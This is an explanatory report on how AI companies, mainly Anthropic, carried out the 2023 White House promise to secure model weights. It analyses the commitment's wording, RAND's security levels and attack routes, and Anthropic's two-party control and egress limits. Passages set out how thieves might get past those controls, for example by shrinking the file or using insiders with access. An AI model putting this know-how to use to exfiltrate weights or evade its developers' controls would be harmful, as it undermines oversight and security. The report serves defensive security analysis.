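# How AI companies carried out their July 2023 White House promise to protect unreleased model weights

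## What are model weights, and why did the White House ask companies to protect them?

On July 21, 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The third, as worded in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Nine more companies joined over the following year. A review on the first anniversary rated progress on the security promise "Good", but a later academic scorecard gave it the lowest mark of the eight commitments.

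### The model as a file

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its developer trains the function rather than writing its behavior by hand. During training, a program runs the network over enormous amounts of text or images and keeps adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs improve. Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023), in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, describe the weights as a software file containing billions to trillions of numbers, and these numbers give the system its abilities, such as doing mathematics or writing essays. Anyone who has a copy of the file and the hardware to run it has the model.

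Producing a file of model weights takes far more money and computing time than copying it. Meta announced the language model LLaMA in February 2023, and its largest version had 65 billion weights. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that training this version took about 21 days on 2,048 specialized chips, equivalent to well over a century of work for a single chip. Someone copying the finished weights needs only the time it takes to download them. The leading commercial models cost more to train. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

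Those figures leave out the expert team and the months of research that go into a trained model. Helen Toner, who directs a security research center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a thief gets the model's capabilities without either, and can then modify the model or build on it. According to RAND, the thief needs only two other things: computing power to run the model, and its architecture, meaning the layout of the network, which the thief might infer from the weights. Stolen chip designs are much less useful. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, pointed out in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that a thief of chip secrets still has to find the means to build the hardware, whereas AI innovations are code and can be put to use quickly.

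RAND also had a practical reason to concentrate on weights. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many employees need to know it. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so an unauthorized copy is easier to notice, and most people who work with the model never need to read the whole file. This helps defenders somewhat, but Toner, speaking of files of several terabytes, judged theft "non-trivial but possible".

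### Theft, misuse and distillation

Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests to a company's online service, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The company runs the model on machines it controls and returns only the output. Some people misuse these services, for example to plan cyberattacks or run scams, but the company can watch for this, refuse requests and close accounts. It can't do any of this when someone runs a stolen copy of the model on other machines.

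The safeguards inside the model would not last long either. Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights can undo much of that by fine-tuning, which is a short round of further training on chosen examples. Scharre and colleagues noted that after Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Llama 2 was free to download, but a thief could fine-tune stolen weights in the same way.

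Distillation falls somewhere between theft and misuse. A developer asks a stronger model questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies do this routinely with their own models. When a competitor does it through an API, it usually breaks the terms of service, and Toner cites a report by Anthropic that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such interactions. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of the practice in September 2026. Toner says that distillation cannot steal a whole model, but that it lets a rival speed up or skip some stages of its own training. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in a June 2026 analysis that distillation also bypasses the defenses around the weights entirely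 (CNAS (2026)). A company could therefore have kept the 2023 promise and still lost a good deal to distillation, so the distillation campaigns are poor evidence that anyone broke it.

### Published, served and unlaunched weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of the weights after that.

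Companies sell other models only as a service, so customers can use them but the weights stay with the developer or the cloud company that hosts them. These weights are hard to isolate because the machines that hold them must process customers' requests over the internet at all hours. People disagree about whether the word "unreleased" in the promise covers these models.

Developers also have models that they have trained, or are still training, but have not launched. Customers don't use these models, so in principle a developer can restrict access to them more tightly, although its own researchers still need to work with them. Unreleased models may also be the most tempting target. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a Chinese company that obtained an unreleased American model could distill it into smaller and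 cheaper models, and so get around US export controls on advanced chips. Since an outsider cannot distill an unreleased model through a public service, they would have to get at the weights or at someone who has access to them.

### The main protections

The companies' later publications repeatedly use several security terms. Access control means deciding which people and programs may reach the weights, and enforcing that decision with accounts, permissions and logs. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or alters the weights, or that an outsider bribes, pressures or tricks such a person into doing so. Access control reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because someone must always have access.

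Encryption at rest scrambles the stored file, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. But a computer normally has to unscramble the weights in its memory before it can run the model, and an attacker who has broken into the running machine may read them there. Encryption in use, which engineers usually call confidential computing, reduces this risk by using special hardware to seal off the weights from the rest of the machine and its administrators while the chips work on them. Two-party control requires a second person's approval before anyone can reach or move the weights. It is mainly meant to stop insiders, but it also helps when an outsider has stolen one employee's password.

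### Why the matter was pressing in 2023

The weights of one well-known model had already leaked before the companies made their promise. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), dated February 24, offered the model to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Applicants whom Meta approved, case by case, could download the weights under a license that ruled out commercial use. Early in March someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies then spread by BitTorrent, which lets users' computers pass files directly to one another. It was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

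Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent a takedown request to the code-sharing site GitHub, and the copy there went offline. By then the file was on an unknown number of private computers. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop for its article *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that the model had ended up "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

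On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, what safeguards it had put in place against wider distribution, and whether it had considered giving access through an API instead (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023). They acknowledged that open models help research and competition, but worried that a company can no longer update or control a model once its files spread beyond the company's own systems.

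The LLaMA episode showed that a leak of this kind is permanent, but it is limited evidence about theft. Meta had itself given the files to people outside the company, so the leak shows little about how well Meta guarded its own servers and nothing about foreign spies.

The fear of foreign spies came from officials. In spring 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, told a House subcommittee that his agency had been urging US companies to secure their AI because it "will be a target of our adversaries". Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* (2023) noted that he did not name China but said he clearly meant it. Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, said on June 21 that China had used stolen intellectual property to build up its wireless network industry and would run the same "playbook"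 in AI if other countries let it. Bloomberg's *US Warns of China’s IP-Theft ‘Playbook’ for AI, Advanced Tech* (2023) noted that China has repeatedly denied such thefts. Both men were predicting from espionage in other industries. In their reported remarks, neither cited a frontier model whose weights a foreign state had already taken.

Meanwhile, the government was talking to the companies in private. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other firms in late April, on the sidelines of a security conference in San Francisco. On May 4 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Keeping AI systems secure from malicious actors was one of three main topics, according to FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting*. A further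 meeting on cybersecurity followed at the companies' request. About a month later, Neuberger told CyberScoop that the White House had given key firms classified cybersecurity briefings and discussed insider threats with them in detail (*Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger on addressing the security threats of AI*). Ee and O'Brien connect the promise on weights directly to these warnings and briefings in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*.

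A company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a model has a financial reason to guard it even without a government request, but the company's own loss is only part of the harm if a dangerous model gets out. RAND argues that a security plan drawn up entirely inside the company may not be enough when its responsibilities extend beyond its own finances. Commercial firms also seldom plan for a determined intelligence service. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission on China, described American AI developers as often relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage, which fits Anthropic or Inflection better than Google or Microsoft. A White House official told reporters at the time of the signing that some of the commitments would change what the companies were already doing, but in the reported remarks the official did not single out the one on weights.

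### Who signed, and what they signed

The seven companies that made the promise in July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* lists senior executives from all seven among those due at the White House on the day of the announcement. Scharre and colleagues judged that the seven included most of the organizations then able to build a frontier model. On September 12, the administration announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth and last signatory on July 26, 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*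 (2024). The government also added to its own defenses when Nakasone announced an AI security center at the NSA on September 28, 2023, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023).

The White House text lists eight promises by the companies. The first three are to test their models for dangerous abilities, with outside experts taking part; to share information about risks with one another and with governments; and to protect proprietary and unreleased weights. The next three are to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, and to publish what their models can and cannot do. The last two are to prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

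The signatories did not agree on whether weights should be secret. Meta published Llama 2 the same week it signed, and Stability AI had already made its image generator, Stable Diffusion, open source. Most of the other July signatories were warier of publishing their models. Ee and O'Brien found nothing in the announcement about how a company should decide whether to publish. A signatory could therefore promise to protect a model's weights before release and then publish them.

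## What exactly did the companies promise?

The weight-security commitment consists of a heading and three sentences in a document of about three pages. The heading, which the White House's fact sheets repeated, is a promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". On its own, this requires very little, since any spending on security counts as investment. The three sentences below it contain four duties that are more specific. The first seven companies accepted them in the White House text of July 2023. Eight more companies accepted identical sentences that September in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, but that document changed which models the duties apply to.

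### The four duties

The companies first promised to treat unreleased weights "as core intellectual property for their business", which means protecting them as carefully as anything else the business depends on. A company would break this promise if, for example, it kept a new model on a shared research drive under looser rules than it applies to its source code. Few companies would knowingly be so careless with such an expensive file, so the promise requires little beyond what they would do out of self-interest.

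They also promised to limit access to "those whose job function requires it". A company would break this promise if any engineer on its network could open the files, or if people kept their access after moving to a team that didn't need it. But each company decides what a job requires, so one could give access to ten people and another to several hundred, and both could be keeping the promise. Security specialists disagree about the right number. Some of the 32 experts whom RAND interviewed for its 2024 report insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND itself suggested having staff work with the model through restricted software that makes the file hard to copy, but the commitment doesn't distinguish between people who can run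 a model and people who can copy it.

The duty on insiders looks the most demanding, but its standard is each company's own practice. Companies must establish a "robust insider threat detection program", which would pick up, for example, an employee who suddenly downloads files unrelated to their work. The program only has to be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". A company would be in breach if it had no such program, or if it monitored access to its source code but not to its weights. But if a company logs who opens its secret product designs and has one employee glance at the logs every few months, it can treat its weights the same way and still be consistent. Only the word "robust" could rule this out, and the text contains no test of robustness.

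This comparison also means different things at different companies. Google and Microsoft had valuable secrets long before they had large language models, so the promise ties their weights to an existing level of protection. At a young company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the most valuable secret may well be the weights themselves. If so, the promise sets no independent standard, because it compares the weights with themselves.

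The last duty is "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment". This covers the machines on which employees train, test and run the model, as well as the archive. Keeping copies on personal laptops or in an online folder without a password would clearly breach it. Less obvious cases depend on the meaning of "appropriately", and the companies did not specify whether they meant appropriate to the model's dangers, to the likely attackers or to the cost. The stated purpose is to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", which includes an employee posting the weights without permission but not a company deciding to publish its own model.

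All four duties concern a company's conduct, so whether its weights were stolen does not settle whether it kept the promise. In Scharre and colleagues' commentary on the announcement, the think-tank researcher Tim Fist warned that in security there is a big difference between doing something on paper and doing it well enough to reduce the risk. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described the eight commitments as often broadly worded and without any enforcement mechanism. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, agreed about enforcement but pointed to an indirect route through the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and has treated broken public promises as such before. To act on the promise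 about weights, the agency would first have to show that a company had fallen short of words like "robust" and "appropriately".

### Which models the promise covers

The duties apply only to weights "for models in scope". A clause near the top of the document defines that scope, and the two versions differ most in that clause.

| Passage | July 2023 text | September 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A page on safety, security and trust, with a call for binding laws | None |
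| Subject | AI technology | Generative AI (foundation) model technology |
| Companies' roles | Not mentioned | Responsibilities differ with a company's role, and risk management with each system's capabilities |
| Duration | Until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force | The same |
| Scope | Generative models more powerful than the current industry frontier, with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of released models | Generative models more powerful than the company's own current best, with no examples |
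| Testing and information sharing | No reference to privacy law or contracts | Both subject to privacy laws, regulations and contracts |
| Weights | A heading and three sentences | The same |

The White House probably changed the scope clause to suit the new signatories. Under the July wording, a company whose models were well behind GPT-4 would have promised nothing about them. However, the added sentence on roles could weaken the promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that some signatories largely do not develop models. Such a company could cite its role as a reason to do little about weights.

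It is also unclear whether the new scope applied to the first seven companies. Wang and colleagues describe the change as a modification of the commitments, which might suggest that it did. But the White House's September fact sheet attributes the second round of promises only to the eight new companies, and neither document mentions replacing the July text. It is safer to assume that each group promised what its own text contains.

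Both versions excluded every model that the companies already had. OpenAI would not have broken its promise if it had guarded GPT-4's weights badly and someone had stolen them the day after the signing. The promise also didn't cover LLaMA, whose leak had helped make the subject urgent. Davis Wright Tremaine told its clients that the commitments applied only to the next generation of models.

The word "current" became ambiguous as the months passed. It could mean current at signing, in which case the July text covers every later model that beats the best of July 2023. It could also mean current when someone applies the clause, so that a model is compared with the best models at that time. Fist used GPT-4 as the baseline and called it "today's best general-purpose AI system". This fits both interpretations, because he was writing within days of the announcement, when they led to the same baseline.

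The Fortune journalists Nolan and Kahn (2025) seem to have adopted the moving reading in their April 2025 article, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. They described the July promise as covering models more powerful than the state of the art "at the time", and judged that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly in scope. They were discussing the promise to publish safety reports, which depends on the same scope clause. Their example doesn't show which reading is correct, because Gemini 2.5 Pro would be in scope under either one. It was much stronger than GPT-4 and, by Google's account, also ahead of its competitors in 2025.

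To see the difference, suppose a company has just trained a model that is better than all its earlier ones but weaker than one a rival has already launched. Does the promise cover the new model's weights?

| | Fixed reading of "current" | Moving reading of "current" |
|---|---|---|
| July text | Yes, if the model beats GPT-4 and the other models available in July 2023; otherwise no | No, because the rival's model is ahead |
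| September text | Yes, because it beats the company's best model of September 2023 | Yes, because it beats the company's previous best |

Which models the promise covers for a July signatory depends entirely on how one reads a single word. The fixed reading covers more models every year, eventually including small, cheap ones that nobody would call frontier models. The moving reading covers very few, and each only briefly. A model could be the strongest in the world while still in the laboratory, then drop out of scope the day a competitor launches something better, even though its weights would be just as dangerous and nearly as valuable as the day before.

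The moving reading also has an odd result under the September text. Once a company finishes its best model, that model becomes its "current most advanced model", and it can't be more powerful than itself. Taken literally, the promise would stop covering the model as soon as it was finished and worth stealing. The "yes" in the table therefore assumes a comparison with the company's earlier models, which is surely what the drafters intended.

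Neither text explains how to measure which of two models is "overall more powerful". A company whose new model wrote better code than GPT-4 but worse prose would have to decide for itself which was more powerful. Fist thought that specialized systems without GPT-4's breadth of abilities were probably out of scope, even though some might be dangerous. A model for designing molecules could be an example.

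### Proprietary, unreleased or both

The heading refers to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", but the duty below it mentions only unreleased ones. This makes no difference for a model still in development, since its weights are both. It matters for the models that earn most of the money, which companies sell as online services while keeping the weights to themselves. Those weights are proprietary, but they count as "unreleased" only if the word describes the weights file rather than the model, which customers can already use.

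The scope clause supports the narrower interpretation. It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among "currently released models", although the developers of all four had kept the weights private. If offering a model as a service counts as releasing it, the promise requires a company to protect the model's weights only until launch. After that, the company could weaken its security without breaking the promise.

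Other passages support the broader interpretation. The duty to keep weights in a secure environment refers to "unsanctioned release", which must mean the escape of the file, since companies launch commercial services deliberately. In the July fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies likewise agree that weights should "be released only when intended". In this sense of "release", OpenAI had never released GPT-4's weights. The word "proprietary" in the heading also supports this interpretation, since it would be redundant if the promise covered only models that no customer had yet seen.

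The broader interpretation also fits the purpose better. A theft does much the same harm a week after the launch as a week before it. RAND's report covers weights in several settings, including the servers that answer customers' requests. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, so they did not treat a public launch as the end of the duty. Still, a company could find support for the narrower interpretation in the document it signed.

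Even the broader reading of "unreleased" doesn't fully protect models on sale. If "current" means current at any given time, a new model falls outside the July promise at launch because it becomes one of the "currently released models". The promise clearly covers the private weights behind a commercial service only if "unreleased" is read broadly and "current" refers to a fixed date.

Meta's promise to protect unreleased weights does not conflict with its open release of Llama 2, because published weights are no longer unreleased. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* mentions the two together.

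### What the text leaves out

The July document describes the companies as making the commitments "immediately", but it sets no deadline for having a detection program running. A company that began work on one in July 2023 and finished two years later could argue that it had kept its word throughout. The document also sets no budget, either as a sum or as a share of a company's training spending.

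The text also doesn't name an attacker. The introduction to the July version refers generally to "cyber and insider threats", although officials had been warning the companies about Chinese espionage for months. Defenses that would stop an amateur hacker are useless against an intelligence agency, so "appropriately" means little without a named attacker. The drafters could have cited an outside standard instead, but the passage on weights doesn't refer to one. The commitment on sharing information does, giving a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, as an example of the standards companies might adopt.

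The companies did not promise to report on their security. They separately agreed to publish reports on significant new models, covering safety tests, limitations and effects on society, but the listed contents do not include how they protect the weights. They also agreed to join a forum that "can facilitate" sharing information about new threats. None of these commitments obliges a company to tell the government, its competitors or the public that someone has stolen a model.

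The July and September fact sheets include one idea that is missing from the commitments themselves. According to both, the companies agree that it is vital to release weights only when they intend to and "when security risks are considered". In July 2023, Paul Scharre called this "a gaping hole", because anyone can strip out a model's safeguards after an intended release. The line requires a company only to consider the risks, after which it may release the weights anyway. Since the line appears only in the White House's summary, it is doubtful that the companies promised even that.

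The promise also covers only the weights, not the knowledge of how to produce them, so a company could lose its best training methods to a competitor without breaking the promise. This knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and an employee could pass on some of it in a short chat. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways of obtaining it.

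Finally, the commitments have no fixed end date. In both versions the companies "intend" them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Davis Wright Tremaine summarized this more firmly, writing that they "will remain in effect" until then. The clause does not specify whose regulations count, so one could argue for a federal rule, a state law or even a European one. It also does not specify whether the eight promises end together or one at a time, so a law on watermarking alone might or might not affect the promise on weights. These gaps leave plenty of room to argue over whether later laws have already ended that promise. The commitments also include no procedure for a company to leave early.

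### RAND's five levels

In May 2024, ten months after the first signing, RAND published a much more detailed account of what protecting weights involves. Of the 32 experts it interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then worked out what a company would need to stop each group. This produced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

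| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Access controls, a log of who opens the files, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider-threat program, approval by several people for sensitive actions, two independent layers of security |
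| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

The duties in the commitment fall at different levels. Giving people only the access they need is part of SL1. An insider-threat program first appears at SL3, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a company that has reached only SL2, so the 2023 promise was fairly ambitious in this respect. But SL3 also requires continuous testing by simulated attackers and monitoring of suppliers, among other measures. A company could probably satisfy the wording of the promise with SL1 protections and a modest detection program. SL4 and SL5 are the levels meant to counter the foreign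 intelligence services that worried American officials in 2023.

RAND also listed 38 ways an attacker might get at the weights, grouped into nine categories. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting software that a company has failed to update. Others include bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, tampering with equipment before delivery and breaking into a building. RAND generally required evidence that someone had used a method in a real attack, but it also included a few that most of the experts who commented considered likely to emerge. The promise does not address all 38, because the list includes distillation, which needs no access to the weights. Eight of the methods are probably too difficult for criminals and insiders but feasible for states, and a company that plans only for ordinary crime could easily overlook them.

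Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Even excellent encryption does not protect the weights if someone has forgotten an unprotected copy on another server. The commitment explicitly mentions cybersecurity and insiders, but it would cover a burglary or a compromised supplier only through its general phrase about a secure environment.

Treating RAND's levels as the standard the companies accepted would be unfair, because 15 of the 16 signed before the report existed. RAND describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and does not prescribe which level a given model needs. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

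RAND's security levels connect each protection to the attacker it should stop, which the promise does not do. Once a company names that attacker, "appropriately secure" has a meaning that others can dispute. The phrase could hardly have meant SL5 in 2023, because RAND judged a year later that nobody could yet reach that level and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which takes the term SL5 from RAND's report, came later still.

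## What did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say they did?

The promise didn't require companies to describe their security, so each signatory chose how much to publish. Anthropic has published a good deal about how it protects its weights, including a list of the attackers it doesn't claim to stop. Google's first progress report was mostly about other subjects. Verb tense matters in all these statements, because the companies often mention controls they are still building alongside those they already have.

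### Anthropic's first 18 months

Anthropic published *Frontier Model Security* (2023) on July 25, four days after the signing. It mainly proposed two-party control over every system that a developer uses to build, train, host or deploy a frontier model. No employee would have standing access to a critical system. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and get it for a limited time. Anthropic argued that even a young AI company could manage this, but said it was still "in the process of implementing" its own recommendations.

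In much of the post, Anthropic advised governments rather than describing its own defenses. It suggested that agencies buying AI require two-party control and secure software development from their suppliers. The software standards it suggested help a customer trace a model back to the company that built it, which is more useful against tampering than theft.

Anthropic added little when it answered the UK government on the same subject. Its *Security controls including securing model weights* opens much like the July post and refers readers to a blog post for the company's practices.

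In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that ties protections to a model's capabilities through AI Safety Levels (ASL). ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3, although the numbering is similar and Anthropic drew on RAND's forthcoming report. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. For that level it repeated the White House promise on weights almost word for word, citing its "commitments earlier this year".

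Anthropic applied the duties to Claude 2, which was already on sale and which the July text listed as a released model. It did not limit them to unreleased weights or to models beyond the current frontier. This suggests that Anthropic either understood the promise to be that broad or was willing to go beyond it.

The policy listed security measures for ASL-2, and Anthropic called the list a superset of its voluntary commitments. An insider risk program would tie access to job roles. Anthropic would strictly control copies of the weights on its network, store the weights only on approved, restricted systems, and watch for distillation. Most of the list is written in terms of what "must" or "should" happen, so it doesn't establish which measures Anthropic had in place that September. Anthropic said that once RAND's report was out, it would publish a fuller list of the measures it had implemented.

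In October 2024, five months after RAND published, Anthropic described the security it planned for ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) keeps this description in its running record of changes to the policy. Several items concern weights directly:

- Employees would get only temporary access to weights, with the fewest permissions that the task allows. They would need a hardware device to prove their identity, a justification and another employee's approval.
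- Researchers would have tools that let them do their work without touching the weights file.
- Security staff would monitor access to the weights, partly by hand and partly with automated detection.
- The company would plant decoys, including fake model weights. No employee has a reason to open a decoy, so anyone who does is probably an intruder.

Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding" and said many of the measures were already in place, but it didn't specify which. Fifteen months after the promise, readers couldn't tell from this list whether two-party control already protected the weights or was still planned.

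### How the two main controls would stop a theft

Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 protections for the first time in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model needed the protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls and explains a few of them. By then Anthropic was using two-party control, as well as limits on outgoing data that it called preliminary.

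Suppose a hacker has tricked an Anthropic researcher into giving away a password. Under two-party control, the researcher's account has no standing access to the weights, so the hacker can't start copying them at once and has to request access. The request requires a justification and a physical security key, which the hacker doesn't have. A second person must then approve the request when it is made, and may well ask the researcher about it. Even if that person approves, the access expires automatically after a limited period. A dishonest researcher would have their own key but would still need a colleague's approval.

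The control also makes suspicious behavior easier to spot, because the security team has fewer sessions to watch when few people have access at once.

Two-party control has weaknesses. If researchers ask for access every day, their colleagues may start to approve requests without reading them. A dishonest researcher with a genuine reason to use the weights can get approval and copy the file while the permission lasts, and two employees can conspire. An outsider who finds a flaw in the server may not need approval. Anthropic also acknowledged that its controls had "exceptions and bypasses" that it was still working to reduce.

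Limits on outgoing data help in some of these cases because they apply no matter who the thief is. Anthropic restricts how quickly data can leave the secure computing environments where the weights are. Because the weights file is so large, a low limit slows down a thief much more than it slows down everyone else. For example, a two-terabyte file would take less than half an hour to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. During that time, the security team could notice the unusual traffic and cut the connection.

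In May 2025 Anthropic had not yet set its limits on outgoing data low enough to make it very difficult for a thief to get the weights out before someone noticed. It expected to do so "over time", so that the limits would work even if the thief had broken into much of the rest of the company's systems. It described this control as more experimental than the others. The immediate benefit was that Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

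A thief could also shorten the delay by storing each weight less precisely. This can shrink the file to a quarter of its size, which would cut the 18 days in the example to less than five, but it usually lowers the model's quality. A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage device. Anthropic did consider physical attacks and five other routes, including employees' devices, suppliers and cloud services.

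According to the same report, Anthropic has other controls in place. Its computers run only approved software, and some changes to the code around the weights need additional reviews. It also has central security logs, automated alerts for suspicious activity and decoys. Partners who host its models must provide equivalent protection, including safeguards against their own insiders. Without that protection, a thief could steal the weights from a partner instead.

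Some of the report's other evidence is less specific to weights. Anthropic lists several security certifications, which cover its security or AI management in general. It also reports that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected to need. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but an audit of a design can't show whether the finished controls work.

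### The attackers outside Anthropic's standard

The ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic lists the attackers it means, which the White House text did not do.

| Within the ASL-3 security standard | Outside it |
|---|---|
| Politically motivated hackers, criminal groups and terrorist organizations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing |
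| Corporate espionage teams | Insiders working for a state |
| State-sponsored programs using broad, untargeted techniques | State-sponsored programs that target Anthropic specifically |
| Employees who have no access to systems that process weights and can't request it | Employees who have such access or can request it |

Anthropic says it excludes the most capable groups because a model at this level should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state that can already build biological weapons gains little from a model that helps beginners. The argument is reasonable about weapons, but a state may also steal a model to strengthen its own industry, as American officials feared in 2023.

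Anthropic also made its ASL-3 security standard less demanding before first using it. In September 2023, it wrote that ASL-3 security should prevent advanced attackers such as states from stealing weights "without significant expense". By May 2025, the standard no longer covered states that target the company.

The exclusion of employees came with a revision of the policy on May 14, 2025, the same month as the activation. According to Anthropic, the earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised version excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defines as those who have continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary researcher with no particular skill at espionage meets this definition if their job involves the weights.

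An insider-threat program would most need to watch these employees. The exclusion doesn't prove that Anthropic broke the White House promise, which requires a detection program but doesn't guarantee that the program will catch anyone. Two-party control applies to these employees too, and Anthropic said it would keep strengthening its protections against them, but it doesn't claim that ASL-3 would stop them.

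### What Anthropic discloses now

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote on its transparency page that its models are protected by two-party controls, checks on each user's access and multifactor authentication. The same sentence was still there in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic clearly states that two-party controls are in place but doesn't specify which systems or models they cover. The sentence appears in a passage about security during outside testing, where Anthropic connects it to a G7 code of conduct rather than to the White House promise.

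The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help beginners make chemical or biological weapons. The current generation of the policy began in February 2026, and its main change was to separate what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

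Anthropic mentions RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, only in its recommendations for the industry. It thinks developers would probably need security roughly at that level for models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. For models that could automate research, Anthropic also recommends that developers prevent even insiders with maximum access, up to the chief executive, from using them to cause catastrophic harm.

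Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the world might end up less safe. That may be correct, but it means Anthropic recommends protecting weights against leading intelligence agencies without promising to do so. For models that could help develop new weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more of the ways people might misuse them.

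Anthropic (2026) sets out its next steps in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it revised in May. By January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, including AI systems. By July 2027 it aims to complete most of a list of improvements that would make its internal systems much harder to break into. It is also funding two research projects on unusually strong security. These are all plans, and the policy describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

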